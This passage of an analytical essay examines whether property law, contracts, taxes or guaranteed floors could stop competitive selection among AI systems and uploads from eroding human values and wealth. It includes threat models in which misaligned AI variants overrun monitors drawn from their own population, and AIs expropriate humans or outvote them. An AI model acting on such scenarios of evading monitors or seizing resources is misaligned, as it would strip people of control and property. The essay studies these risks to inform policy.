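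The sanction can be any loss that people or monitors impose, such as a developer retiring a misaligned model or customers leaving it. Mohseni's condition therefore covers the purchasing decisions and retirements that Boudry relies on, but it requires the resulting loss to exceed what a misaligned system gains by giving people nothing.

If the monitors are AI systems from the population they watch, they become less effective as misalignment spreads among them. In the example with 60% detection, misaligned variants die out if they start below about 17% of the population and take over if they start above that level. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside that population.

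He also simulated a path along which AI becomes a thousand times more capable and gradually stops needing people. At the start, 80% of the AI population cared about people almost as much as the model allows, and 1% did not care at all. When the mix of AI variants stayed fixed, average human welfare fell below its pre-AI level three-quarters of the way along the path. With selection this happened earlier, at 68% of the way when selection was slow and 29% when it was fast.

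One AI that cares a lot about people would not solve the problem. When several AI systems care about people, each benefits if another spends resources on human welfare. Those that care most end up spending the resources, so they grow more slowly, and the resources available for people shrink. Human welfare is then a public good among AI systems, much as checking is among people in Lo and Zhao's model.

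### What the two models assume

In both models, AI's independence matters more than its intelligence, and benefits shared by all AI systems do not protect the systems that provide them. Those systems are protected only if someone distinguishes them from unhelpful ones and treats them differently. Both models also allow for a world where AI gives people something, but less than they need.

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI that depends completely on people cannot drive them to extinction. In Mohseni's, such an AI can still leave them worse off than before if it has enough bargaining power. These results are compatible, because people can survive and still be worse off.

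The models reach these conclusions from different assumptions. Lo and Zhao's model requires failures that hit a whole lineage at once and copies that act independently of each other. If all the copies in a lineage always did the same thing, partial helpfulness would no longer be the best insurance. Mohseni's model requires a fixed stock of resources and, for most results, an AI population that bargains as a single party. He also assumes, without showing it, that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. But AI might continue to depend on people if new tasks for them keep appearing.

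The most important assumption in both models is that helping people slows an AI's growth unless people deliberately make up the difference. Boudry's optimism is reasonable where customers pay enough for help that the most helpful systems also grow fastest. That probably describes many AI products now, but it does little to protect people who are not customers, or things that customers value but will not pay extra for.

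Mohseni advises tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still comes from people, and setting up commitments and sanctions while people have something to bargain with. Hanson would rely instead on a law that both people and AI accept. Mohseni doubts that such a law could protect people once they had no leverage left, unless whoever enforced it cared about them.

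## What property, contract and the ban on force can prevent

In his 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argued for relying on law. When he asked his students what kind of robots they wanted in future, most wanted weak ones with low status and no values of their own. Experts at a workshop were readier to accept powerful robots, but thought it very important to give them the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing the main point. He argued that people who had to move abroad would want a place where they could earn a living, buy good things cheaply and not fear for their lives or property, rather than a country of sickly people or one picked from a survey of its citizens' beliefs.

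He argued that once machines can do nearly everything better than people, our situation will most resemble that of retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. If AIs dealt with humans under the same law they used among themselves, people could live on what they owned. In a very rich economy, even a modest holding might buy a comfortable life.

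People may need to live this way because human wages could fall below subsistence. A 2025 essay from Epoch AI gives a guess of about 1 in 3 for the chance of this happening within 20 years. It adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity, but of these only dividends come from something they own. Hanson's comparison therefore suits people with savings much better than people without, since a permissive framework protects what people have, and many have very little.

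### Paying successors to stay loyal

The philosopher David Chalmers worried that superintelligent machines might compete with humans for resources and act on different values. Hanson (2012), in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, replied that older generations have often had the same two worries about younger ones. Market economies already partly address the worry about resources, since people save in midlife and strangers later keep the promise to support them. To address the worry about values, he proposed bequests that pay later generations to keep particular loyalties, such as to a religion or custom. At 3% a year after inflation, a $1,000 bequest would grow to about $7 million in 300 years.

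People could use their property to protect values without any government choosing those values. If a music lover's estate pays any mind that gives concerts, giving concerts pays better, and selection shifts in favour of minds that give them. But the estate spends money that other owners reinvest, so its share of total wealth falls. It can also buy performances more easily than a love of music, because a court can check whether a performance took place.

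Chalmers's ideal was AI systems that people could prove would always have benign values and pass them on to any systems they created. Hanson thought even attempting this would take very strict controls. In his blog summary, *Chalmers Reply #2*, he called contracts "easier, safer and more workable". He argued that later generations would hesitate to break old contracts because doing so could weaken the contracts their own society depended on.

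He also conceded that crime, fraud, taxation and hyperinflation sometimes dilute retirement promises, and that courts enforce few conditions on bequests because people dislike letting the dead control the living. The retirement half of the proposal therefore has a long record, but the half that would preserve values is mostly untested and would require a change in the law.

In reply to the 2009 essay, Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, argued that sharing values would in principle be far better than trading. People gain a lot from trade with the world economy, but they would gain much more if it were devoted to pleasing them. An AI would have to want its owner to be comfortable. Liking the same things as its owner would not be enough, since two people who each want comfort for themselves may do nothing for each other.

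Grace nevertheless agreed with Hanson that law deserves more attention. It is hard to tell whether a much smarter agent has particular values, because an observer cannot predict what it would do if it had them. It is easier to check whether it follows a simple rule. People already treat companies this way. An inspector can find out whether a firm gave its staff proper breaks, but could hardly work out whether its policy on breaks was the best one by everybody's values. But Grace thought that if the first AI were so powerful that nobody else had a say, its values would matter most.

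### Whether AIs would rob owners who produce nothing

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that the market would preserve a eudaemonic way of life, even though people who value it can spend their own money on it. Other agents may rob the eudaemonic agents or turn the government against them, the eudaemonic agents' own preferences may change, and each of them may leave it to others to pay for the survival of their kind.

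A ban on force and theft prevents robbery only if somebody enforces it. Humans who produced nothing could do little of the enforcing, so they would depend on AIs having their own reasons to respect human property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that giving AIs contract and property rights would let them make many small trades with people, which would make peace more profitable than violence. They add that such rights are "not a panacea". Their argument assumes that AIs still want to buy human labour.

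Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights* does not need that assumption. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take everything Alaskans own, worth roughly $1 trillion. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then fear being next, and would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason not to rob humans. Assadi cites Russia after 1917 as evidence that insecure property is ruinous. The Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all land and factories, and industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation probably does not explain the whole collapse.

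In *48*, a podcast interview with Assadi, Filan (2026) objected that AIs could draw a clear line between owners who do useful work and owners who do none, and that robbing only the second group would not frighten anyone who still worked. Assadi answered that today's useful AIs would expect better models to replace them one day, and would then be living on savings themselves. His answer holds as long as AI keeps improving, or AIs look forward to retiring for some other reason. It would fail for an AI that never expected to be replaced, unless that AI still needed the work of others who expected to be replaced.

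Assadi accepts that the argument also fails if one AI can do everything alone, or if AIs coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights among themselves. The first could happen if AI improved its own software explosively fast, and Assadi gives such rapid improvement a 5–10% chance. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or something similar at about 5–10% if AIs get property rights and perhaps twice that if they do not. These figures are guesses by one person, who supports AI property rights but does not expect them to remove the danger.

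Fear of being next also seems to protect people better against losing everything than against losing a lot. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American tribes to take up modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up most of the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Assadi thinks this plan, just or not, made economic sense for the United States. Andrew Jackson's later decision to take the Cherokees' remaining land did not make economic sense, because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises. Some AIs might similarly calculate that they could take most of what humans own without alarming each other too much.

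Hanson hopes that uploads would leave ordinary humans alone as the retirees of their world, but in *The Age of Em*, uploads live through millennia in a single calendar year. Caplan calculated that if each generation of uploads had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over one human year, or roughly 100 generations, would be about 40%. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the first year or two.

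Caplan's calculation assumes the risk stays the same in every generation. If each generation that kept the law made the next more likely to keep it, the total risk could be much lower. It could also be higher. Filan and Assadi both worried about a chain reaction, in which one theft leaves everyone else with less reason not to steal.

### Losses that break no law

The ban on force and theft directly addresses only one route to value erosion, which is robbery. People can also lose ground without any crime because their wealth grows more slowly than that of others, such as the reinvestors in the earlier example. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect AI to make the resulting inequality much more extreme once capital can fully replace labour. They argue that unless governments tax capital, nearly everything will end up with those who were richest at the start, and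 in particular with those who save most and invest for the long run.

Secure property helps somewhat when resources are fixed. Once every piece of land has an owner and total wealth has stopped growing, reinvestors can gain land only if someone sells it. A family of music lovers that spent its rental income and never sold could keep its land indefinitely. The family could still lose the land if heirs accepted a good offer, or if costs such as taxes and repairs rose above the rent.

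Permissive rules prevent only some of the harm from unlimited copying. Anyone who makes a copy has to pay for its hardware or find a lender who will, so a population explosion does not directly use up other people's property. It could make landowners richer, because billions of new minds would need space and energy. But the rules don't keep wages up, so people who own only their labour would lose as badly as they would without the rules. Copying also creates new voters if every mind gets a vote.

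The rules don't cover unowned resources until someone claims them. Bostrom says strict property rights might limit the destruction to things that eudaemonic agents never owned. These agents might also colonise some new territory, but he expects that more efficient competitors would eventually get to the rest first. If the agents' handicap were as small as Shulman estimated, they would get a much larger share of the new territory.

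### Changing preferences and shared costs

Bostrom's second objection is that secure property does not preserve a way of life if the owners stop wanting to live that way, or leave their wealth to heirs who never did. The ban on fraud forbids changing people's minds by lying to them for money, but most influence is legal. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, an essay from early 2026, compares people dealing with far more capable AIs to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. The parents can often change what the child wants just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new.

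The law gives children special protection for this reason. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* suggests that adults may need something similar, and calls this a form of paternalism that no longer fits classical liberal assumptions. One reader was less sure, noting that many modern societies restrict addictive products and remain mostly liberal. That seems right for limited restrictions, but it is less clear how far a law could go in deciding which honest arguments an AI may put to an adult.

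Contracts could help people who want to protect their values. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which a person who plans to modify their mind first gives trusted friends the power to reverse the change. An upload could appoint an earlier copy of itself as the judge. A permissive framework would enforce such pacts but would not require anyone to sign one, and people whose values had already drifted would see no need to. Signing might also put someone at a competitive disadvantage, because the friends could reverse a change that made that person a better worker.

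His remaining objection is that no individual has enough reason to pay for something that many people want. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 a year to make sure that minds with friendships and hobbies still exist in the distant future, and that a fund could do this for $50 million a year. Together they would be willing to pay $100 million, twice the cost. But each person's $100 covers only one part in 500,000 of the budget, so each can keep the money and expect almost the same result, and if everyone reasons this way, the fund gets nothing.

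Contract law offers a partial solution here too. People could sign pledges that become binding only when the total reaches $50 million, so nobody pays for a fund that fails. Each person would still do best if others reached the total without them. This free-rider problem does not affect everything that eudaemonic agents value. Someone who enjoys music pays for their own concerts without any fund, so people with secure incomes would sustain some of these activities. The fund would matter for minds that nobody alive has a personal reason to support.

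The table sets out what rules against force, theft and fraud can do about each route to erosion, assuming that someone enforces them.

| Route | Effect of the rules | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and conquest | Stop it | Rare failures of enforcement add up over many generations |
| Political capture | Leave it untouched | A majority or a rich lobby changes the law legally |
| Slower growth | Leave it untouched | Owners keep their wealth but hold a smaller share |
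| Unlimited copying | Slow it | Wages fall, though copiers cannot take others' property |
| Unowned resources | Leave it untouched | The fastest claimants get most of what is left |
| Preference change | Slow it | Honest persuasion and gradual drift continue |
| Under-supplied public goods | Slow it | People pool money by contract, but many stay out |

"Slow" overstates the effect in some of these rows. For preference change and public goods, it means only that people who foresee the problem can use contracts to deal with part of it.

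### A promise that helps selfish people more

The ability to make binding promises can make cooperative people rarer, even though it seems good for them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a population in which people meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma once. In its numerical example, each person earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

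Some people in the model are selfish and always defect if they can. Others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation and will cooperate if the other person is likely enough to do the same. Nobody can see which kind they have met. Without AI, all conditional cooperators therefore defect whenever they make up less than half of the population.

Ao and Wu then let each person choose an AI to act for them. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can choose whether to cooperate, and everyone can see which kind the other person has chosen. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows it will cooperate and so cooperates too, but a selfish person takes advantage of it.

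Suppose a third of the population are conditional cooperators. In the model, 60% of them choose the moral AI. Before it existed, everyone defected and earned 1. Now conditional cooperators earn 1.16 on average and selfish people earn 1.8. Both groups earn more than before, but selfish people gain more, and whichever type earns more is assumed to become more common. The share of conditional cooperators falls from a third towards a sixth, at which point nobody uses the moral AI, and everyone defects and earns 1 again. Without the moral AI, the share would have stayed at a third, because both types would have earned the same.

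Conditional cooperators keep choosing a device that costs them money because of the extra satisfaction they get. Selection in the model depends only on earnings, which do not include this satisfaction. This is value erosion on a small scale, without theft or broken promises.

If people sometimes fail to notice which AI the other person is using, the moral AI becomes less attractive, so selection stops sooner and more conditional cooperators remain. If the moral AI's safeguards occasionally fail and let the user defect, people use it for longer and even fewer conditional cooperators remain.

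The result depends on quite specific assumptions. People must meet at random, deal with each other only once and hide their preferences. Choosing an AI must cost nothing, and the moral AI must cooperate with everyone, even people it can see are free to cheat. The most important assumption here is that nobody may refuse to deal.

A permissive framework allows people to refuse to deal with others. When Ao and Wu add this right to their model, one possible outcome is that everyone uses the moral AI and turns away anyone who does not. Selfish people and conditional cooperators then both earn 3, and selection against conditional cooperators stops. But selfish people still earn more in other possible outcomes, and the model does not predict which outcome a society would reach. Ordinary contracts also bind both sides, whereas the moral AI binds only its user. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues,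 contracts that bind both sides kept cooperation high even under selection. The model is therefore a good warning about one-sided promises but much weaker evidence against contracts in general.

### When the law itself changes hands

Every protection in the table depends on the law staying as it is. Bostrom counts legislation that unfairly favours non-eudaemonic interests as one of the subtler forms of robbery. Hanson also acknowledged in 2009 that people who prosper under a democracy's laws might worry that large numbers of newcomers would vote to overturn those laws.

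*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how this could happen without any crime. In its scenario, robots join the workforce as legal persons, soon do almost all valuable work, and become the main buyers of goods. Humans then become a minority of voters, with little political power even as a bloc. A reader of Hanson's blog summary imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. This would not take anything a human owned, because nobody owns the air. The AIs would subsidise the humans already alive, but anyone born later would have to buy oxygen at the market price.

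Capture can also happen outside elections. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that companies whose AI agents enforce the law could direct those agents to ignore certain laws when that suits the business. It also warns that perfect enforcement by AI could make laws harder to reform. That would be dangerous if the laws were bad, but it might help preserve good ground rules.

Owning nearly everything at the start may not protect humans either. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humans in an AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned almost all the capital, controlled politics and lived mostly on rents, but industry still displaced them. Millidge expects the same to happen to humans in a competitive AI economy, even if the change is peaceful and the rule of law survives.

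The comparison partly supports both sides. Aristocrats who kept their land could remain rich for generations after factory owners had overtaken them, which is roughly the retirement Hanson has in mind. But they also lost political control, and after that they kept their estates only because the new majority let them.

Ground rules can therefore protect the absolute amount people own, but not their share of the total. Even the absolute amount is hard to protect for long if that share keeps shrinking, because people then have less and less money, labour and voting power to defend the rules. Assadi expects AIs to end up controlling most property whatever the law says, and is relying on them to want secure property for themselves. If they do, a small human share could be safe for a very long time, but if another arrangement suits them better, people will keep their property only until the law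 changes.

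## When a rule that protects values becomes a chosen end

A society that wants to protect a way of life as well as people's property may have to change what selection favours. Bostrom recommends this if the default course of evolution turns out to be as bad as in his scenarios.

Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" first rejects doing nothing. If a plague killed every mammal, the success of the germs would not make that a good outcome, which counts against the view some people may hold that fitter agents deserve to inherit the world. The two remaining options are to stop fitness-maximising agents from arising or to change the fitness function so that eudaemonic agents can compete.

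### Taxes and subsidies for kinds of minds

Bostrom does not rely on prevention, because new variants can arise unpredictably and some people alive today would already put multiplying first. Prevention would require those people to disappear from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to make that happen. He would reserve prevention for cases where it takes little effort and the harm is clear. One example is a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

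He therefore prefers to change the incentives by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds with a eudaemonic design. A ban on outsourcing would be crude, because renting an ability is often the cheapest way to get a job done. Suppose an upload saves $100 a month by renting an arithmetic module and $10 by renting an executive module to run its life. With a monthly tax of $30 on each, it would still rent the arithmetic module but would make its own decisions. He also suggests limiting what non-eudaemonic agents may own and banning the most dangerous types.

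Bostrom has the fairly modest goal of giving eudaemonic agents "at least some niche" in which they are the fittest. He would leave most other agents alone, since many would be useful, as other species are to humans. Only agents that reduce the total room for eudaemonic life would be a problem.

### Three questions to ask about a rule

Hanson's view of law is almost the opposite. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he writes that if others get what they want mainly through trade, "you shouldn't much care what exactly they want". Bostrom's policies, by contrast, require somebody to care a great deal about what others want. They seem to serve a designed end, meaning an outcome or a kind of agent that the rules are written and adjusted to secure.

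Three questions help to show whether a rule has a designed end:

1. Does the rule name a result or a kind of agent?
2. Must someone readjust the rule until the result appears?
3. Must someone judge which lives are valuable?

The table applies them to six rules that might slow value erosion. A "yes" means someone has chosen at least part of the outcome, but it does not make the rule bad.

| Rule | Names a result or a kind of agent? | Needs readjusting? | Needs a judge of lives? |
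|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on force | No | No | No |
| Unowned resources allotted in advance | Only the starting shares | No | No |
| Duty to endow each new copy | No | Not if the sum is fixed | Not if the sum is fixed |
| Common fund for shared goods | Depends on its charter | Budgets change, but need no target | Yes, the voters |
| Taxes that differ by type of mind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on creating certain values | Yes | Probably, as new variants appear | Usually |

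**Bans on force** come closest to pure ground rules, although a legislature still has to decide whom they protect. Bostrom notes that few people object to erasing computer code, or to a surgeon removing part of a brain to help the rest of it work. A rented arithmetic module might count as a tool, a person or part of a person. All six rules depend on who counts as a person, and deciding that is close to deciding which lives are worth most, though not quite the same.

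**Claims to unowned resources.** Suppose everyone alive on a certain date received an equal claim to the stars of the Milky Way, which would come to at least a dozen each. Nobody could win a star by getting there first, so there would be no reason to race. Owners could then sell, and the rule would not specify who should own what a thousand years later. The cut-off date matters because if later copies of people also received stars, the best way to get more would be to copy oneself. Equal lots are also a choice, though one that people would have to make only once. Lots in proportion to present wealth would be just as easy to define and would probably lead to a very different world.

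A duty to endow each new copy of a mind would put the cost of supporting it on whoever makes it, whereas free copying would bankrupt a guaranteed income. If a mind costs $1,000 a year to run and safe investments return 5%, an endowment of $20,000 would let each copy live without working. Anyone who wanted a million copies would first need $20 billion, whatever their reasons. If the law instead required "enough for a decent life", someone would have to decide what is decent and revise the sum as prices changed.

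The duty would reduce poverty more than it would weaken selection. A copy of a pure reinvestor would reinvest its endowment, and its line would keep gaining wealth as before. The copy might also give the money straight back to its maker, and then the duty would hardly slow copying. A legislature could forbid such gifts, but a loan or a cheap contract for services would have much the same effect.

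Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as something that everyone likes, such as civilisations of happy people. Acting alone, each would fill their galaxy with these simulations. If they all agreed to create the happy civilisations instead, each would get a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, and so would be a thousand times better off by their own standards.

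Each of them would do even better by letting the others pay. Forethought finds this problem surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, even for superintelligent negotiators. For instance, someone might edit their own mind to stop caring about the shared good, and so have no reason to contribute. Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax people to fund goods they vote for.

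Such a fund need not have a written purpose, but voters would choose one each time they approved a budget, and the minority would have to pay for things it did not want. The voters might also choose badly. Forethought mentions sadism and nothingness as aims people could conceivably come to share. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* predicts only limited agreement on values in the future. People now agree widely on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement may not extend to what people should ultimately use them for.

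**Taxes that differ by type of mind** are the clearest designed end on the list. Bostrom would set the tax high enough for the eudaemonic type to keep thriving, so officials would have to set a target and classify minds to decide who should pay. A tax on outsourcing could apply to everyone, like a sales tax. But an upload could avoid it by buying a module outright and installing it, and officials would then have to decide which minds still counted as whole.

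Taxing uploads separately might also make conflict more likely. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson argues that violence is more common between groups that live apart. Short people do not band together to kill tall people, he says, partly because some of their best friends are tall. He therefore thinks it might be especially unwise to tax uploads heavily or treat them as property. If he is right, a tax meant to protect human values could weaken the shared interest in law that protects human property.

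**Bans on creating certain values.** A ban on making minds that want to torture or kill people, like a law against building bombs, is close to the ban on force. A ban on minds that would obey every law but care only about growth is much harder to justify as a ground rule, because it excludes them for what they would win legally. It would also be hard to decide which minds to ban. An audience member told Carlsmith that the first "locust-like" agents, those that care only about growth, would probably be only partly like that. Carlsmith replied that the same approach would apply to intermediate cases. An authority would then have to decide how much a mind may care about growth, and reconsider as new kinds of minds appeared.

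### A levy that holds shares steady

The earlier example of reinvestors shows why officials might have to keep resetting a tax. The reinvestors' wealth grows 5% a year and everyone else's grows 4%. If the government takes L percentage points a year from the reinvestors' wealth, their share x changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(a − L − b)

where a and b are the two growth rates before the levy. A levy of one point makes the last bracket zero, so if the reinvestors own 1% of all wealth, they will go on owning 1%.

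This works only while the gap stays at exactly one point. If the reinvestors find better investments and start earning 6%, they grow one point faster than everyone else even after the levy, and they own half of everything after about 460 years, just as they would have with no levy in the original example. If the others become thriftier and the gap falls to half a point, the same levy halves the reinvestors' small share about every 140 years. Officials would have to keep measuring the gap and changing the rate to match it, so they would be pursuing a particular division of wealth even if the law never mentioned one.

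The right rate also depends on where the money goes. The example assumes that the government spends it on something like public concerts. If the government instead gave it to the second group, and that group saved it, the correct levy would be 1 − x points, which is almost a full point when reinvestors own 1% of the wealth and half a point when they own half.

The levy might also fall on the wrong agents. A patient music lover who saves now to hold concerts later behaves exactly like a pure reinvestor. To spare the music lover, tax officials would have to inspect minds and trust what they found. If they taxed both, they would punish the strategy that lets agents with good values keep up. A one-point tax on everyone's wealth would avoid this problem, but by itself it would not affect selection, because the two groups would grow at 4% and 3%, leaving the same gap as before.

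A fixed reserve, by contrast, protects an amount of wealth rather than a share of it. Suppose a society once sets aside a tenth of its wealth in a trust, which keeps its original value and spends only its income. Nobody has to adjust the trust when growth rates change, but if the rest of the economy grows 4% a year, the trust will hold only about 0.2% of total wealth after a century.

That difference disappears for resources that cannot grow. A reserve of a tenth of the galaxy's stars would remain a tenth for as long as anyone enforced it. Reserves are therefore most useful when agents compete for a fixed stock of matter and energy, which is also when erosion is most dangerous. A reserve that belonged to the people already living there would be close to ordinary property, but if it were set aside for minds with friendships and hobbies, someone would have to decide which minds qualified.

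### Hayek on rules that serve no particular purpose

The distinction between ground rules and designed ends owes much to Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. He contrasts the order of a whole society, which nobody designed, with organisations such as firms. A firm runs on commands and on rules for carrying them out, and both serve the results its leaders want. He argues that the rules of a free society should be independent of any common purpose, so that people can use what they know for their own ends. Hayek proposed Greek names for the two kinds of rule (IEA, 1968). A *nomos* is a universal rule of just conduct, and a *thesis* is a rule that applies to particular people or serves the rulers' ends.

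Hayek allows the rules of a free society to apply to whole classes of people, as long as they do not name individuals. A tax on every mind that rents an executive module could be general in this sense. It would still fit his theory poorly, because whoever set it would want a particular population of minds and would adjust the tax to get it.

He is also suspicious of exceptions, because people can usually see what a restriction achieves but not what it prevents. Restrictions therefore look better than they are when a government considers them one at a time. A tax on outsourcing, for example, might preserve familiar minds but prevent better ones that nobody has yet imagined. Hayek (1971), in *Principles or Expediency?*, adds that each intervention can lead people to accept principles that make further intervention seem necessary, though he denies that every small departure must end in totalitarianism.

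That is a good argument for caution about restrictive rules, but it applies to permissive rules too, because people can also easily overlook the losses from competition. If friendship became slightly less common every decade for 500 years, nobody would have decided to give it up, and few people would notice the change within their lifetimes.

Hayek's account of where good rules come from raises a deeper difficulty. He thought that some groups hit on useful rules without foreseeing their effects, and that other peoples often adopted the complex way of life that resulted. If he is right, the rules that liberals admire came from selection among groups and spread partly because they helped those groups succeed. Farming spread in a similar way, although it made many early farmers shorter and sicker.

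Hayek can fairly answer that the origin of a rule is not its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* compares such orders to languages, which evolved without anyone foreseeing the result. People can speak English without aiming at its growth. But the past success of these rules shows that they suited groups of humans, who age, have children slowly and depend on each other. It is much weaker evidence that the rules would preserve what humans care about among minds that can copy themselves in an afternoon.

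Hayek also accepts that people can improve a society by revising the general rules it has inherited. According to Econlib's *F.A. Hayek*, he saw legislation as perhaps the only practical remedy when judge-made law developed in a bad direction, such as favouring a ruling elite. Barry (1982) asks whether the universal rules really emerge on their own or need some deliberate design. If they need design, the designers have to consider results, at least in broad terms. Someone who would revise the law because it favoured an elite could presumably also revise it because one kind of mind was about to own everything. The revision would fit best with Hayek's theory if it applied generally and did not need constant tuning.

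### Nozick on keeping a pattern

The philosopher Robert Nozick objects that once a society has reached whatever distribution it considers fair, it cannot maintain it without "continuous interference with people's lives". In his example, which Essential Scholars (2023) recounts, fans each pay 25 cents to see the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain becomes rich and the original distribution is gone, yet the fans got what they wanted, and people who don't care about basketball have as much as before.

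The levy on reinvestors fits this description well. People's free choices about saving and spending reopen the gap every year, and the government has to close it again. Selection makes Nozick's problem worse because a line of copies that reinvests everything can keep going indefinitely, whereas Chamberlain will eventually retire.

The writer Julian Sanchez doubts that the point about interference has much force by itself, because it depends on Nozick's separate claim that a distribution is just if it arises through free transactions from a just starting point. Anyone who rejects that claim can regard the interference as an ordinary annual tax. Courts and police also interfere continually to protect property, so interference can hardly be condemned just because it never ends.

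The basketball example also leaves out what makes value erosion dangerous. Chamberlain's extra money doesn't make the people who stay home worse off. But if he and his copies used the money to buy up a fixed supply of land, or to change the law, people who had never bought a ticket could lose a great deal. Nozick's argument, though strong when one person's gain leaves everyone else alone, is much weaker when gains turn into power over others.

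### Whether any rules are neutral

Bostrom answers critics of his policies by arguing that laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already affect which kinds of agents multiply in every society. He therefore thinks it would be misleading to describe the policies as "helping the weak and unfit", since how a society is organized partly defines who is fit.

He is right, as the two arithmetic markets showed on a small scale, so a defender of permissive rules cannot claim that those rules are neutral between ways of life.

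A rule can affect an outcome without aiming at it. A football league that widens its goals will help some teams and hurt others. But a league that keeps changing the width until its favourite team wins is aiming at an outcome, and the other teams will soon put more effort into influencing the league than into playing football. The risk of such lobbying seems to be the best reason to prefer rules that nobody readjusts. If officials could raise or lower a tax for each kind of mind, every kind would have reason to fight over the rates, and the richest and most numerous would have a good chance of winning.

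### The control needed to stop rival values

Carlsmith takes the case for intervention seriously but is also frightened by it. If some values have an advantage, the classic answer is to prevent agents with those values from arising or becoming powerful enough to matter. Enforcing a ban on creating locust-like agents might require limits on space settlement, reproduction, new technology or weapons. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

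He is not sure such control is possible. The authorities would have to foresee which values would be competitive. They would also have to manage conflicts among themselves and keep their own values from drifting, without stopping all growth and learning. Selection operates at many levels, and it is unclear whether they would have to shut down all of it.

Even if control is possible, people who ask for it tend to imagine the version they would choose. They might instead get a totalitarian government, or something like a guild that keeps newcomers out and slowly gets worse at its job. Officials who can search minds for a love of growth could also use that power to look for disloyalty.

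Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that the best futures would probably require constraining competition a good deal, at least where locust-like values are involved. Some of this control might be needed anyway to stop people from creating sadistic minds or technologies that could destroy everything. One listener suggested excluding only the locusts and letting every other value system flourish. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values had an unfair advantage, but thought one would first have to go through the other ways good values might lose. When another listener remarked that his conclusion sounded a lot like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, Carlsmith said that the true answer is sometimes boring and more or less accepted the comparison.

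### A floor with no target above it

A middle position is to guarantee a minimum for valued ways of life and leave everything above it to competition. Bostrom's "at least some niche" is close to this, as is his fallback aim of keeping the resources of eudaemonic agents above zero. Guaranteeing a minimum requires less interference than holding shares steady. Pomona College's *Philosophy 33*, a set of course notes on Nozick, makes a similar point about schools. Truly equal educational opportunity would require a great deal of government interference, and getting every public school to meet a standard would require much less, though Nozick would still object to the taxes.

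The fixed reserve is one kind of floor. Another would guarantee people part of a growing total. Suppose the government taxes everyone's wealth at a rate t and divides the money equally among all people. If reinvestors make up a fraction n of the population, and both groups save what they receive, the share equation gains a second term:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(a − b) + t(n − x)

Suppose reinvestors are 1% of the population, the growth gap is the usual one percentage point, and the tax is 1% a year. Their share of wealth then stops rising at 10%, whereas without the tax it would approach 100%. If the gap widened to two points and the tax stayed the same, their share would settle at about 51%. That would be a large loss for everyone else, but they would still own nearly half of all wealth. This scheme has no target and treats every type of mind alike, and nobody has to reset it.

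The scheme depends heavily on who counts as a person. If every copy received a full payment and reinvestors copied themselves until they were 90% of the population, they would end up with about 95% of the wealth, even with the original gap. The scheme would therefore need a limit on copying, or a rule that copies share their maker's payment. It also works less well if the second group spends the payments instead of saving them.

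Both of these floors protect people's resources, which they may use however they like. If the owners gradually lose interest in friendship and art, a secure income will not restore that interest. A floor could protect friendship and art directly, for example by reserving some resources for minds that have them, but someone would then have to decide which values to protect. Such a floor is a designed end, though a limited one. If the choice is wrong, the society wastes the reserved resources, while a mistake in a worldwide ban on certain values could affect every mind that would ever exist.

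This limit on the harm mistakes can do seems to be the best argument for a floor. The main argument against a floor is that it may protect very little. If a tenth of the galaxy's stars go to eudaemonic life and locusts burn the rest, Bostrom would still count most of the possible value as lost. A higher floor would save more, but it would leave less to competition and require more confidence about which lives are valuable.

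A floor can also become a target. Supporters of valued ways of life would want to raise it whenever those ways of life seemed to be doing badly, and if they succeeded every time, they would in effect be managing the outcome. A constitution could fix the floor, preferably as a quantity of energy or matter, so that changing prices gave nobody a reason to reopen the question. But the agents above the floor would eventually hold most of the wealth, and the floor would last only while they found it easier to honour than to remove. A region that maintained such a floor alone might also fall behind regions that did not.

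## How widely the rules must hold

A region that guarantees a floor for valued ways of life, or taxes minds for outsourcing their thinking, gives up some output that it could have invested. Bostrom argues that this would defeat any purely local attempt to steer evolution. A government may decide which kinds of agents do well inside its borders, but selection among governments will work against it unless its policies also happen to maximise production. Powers that care only about output outgrow those that spend some of it on eudaemonic life, and the latter eventually become marginal, die out or repeal their policies.

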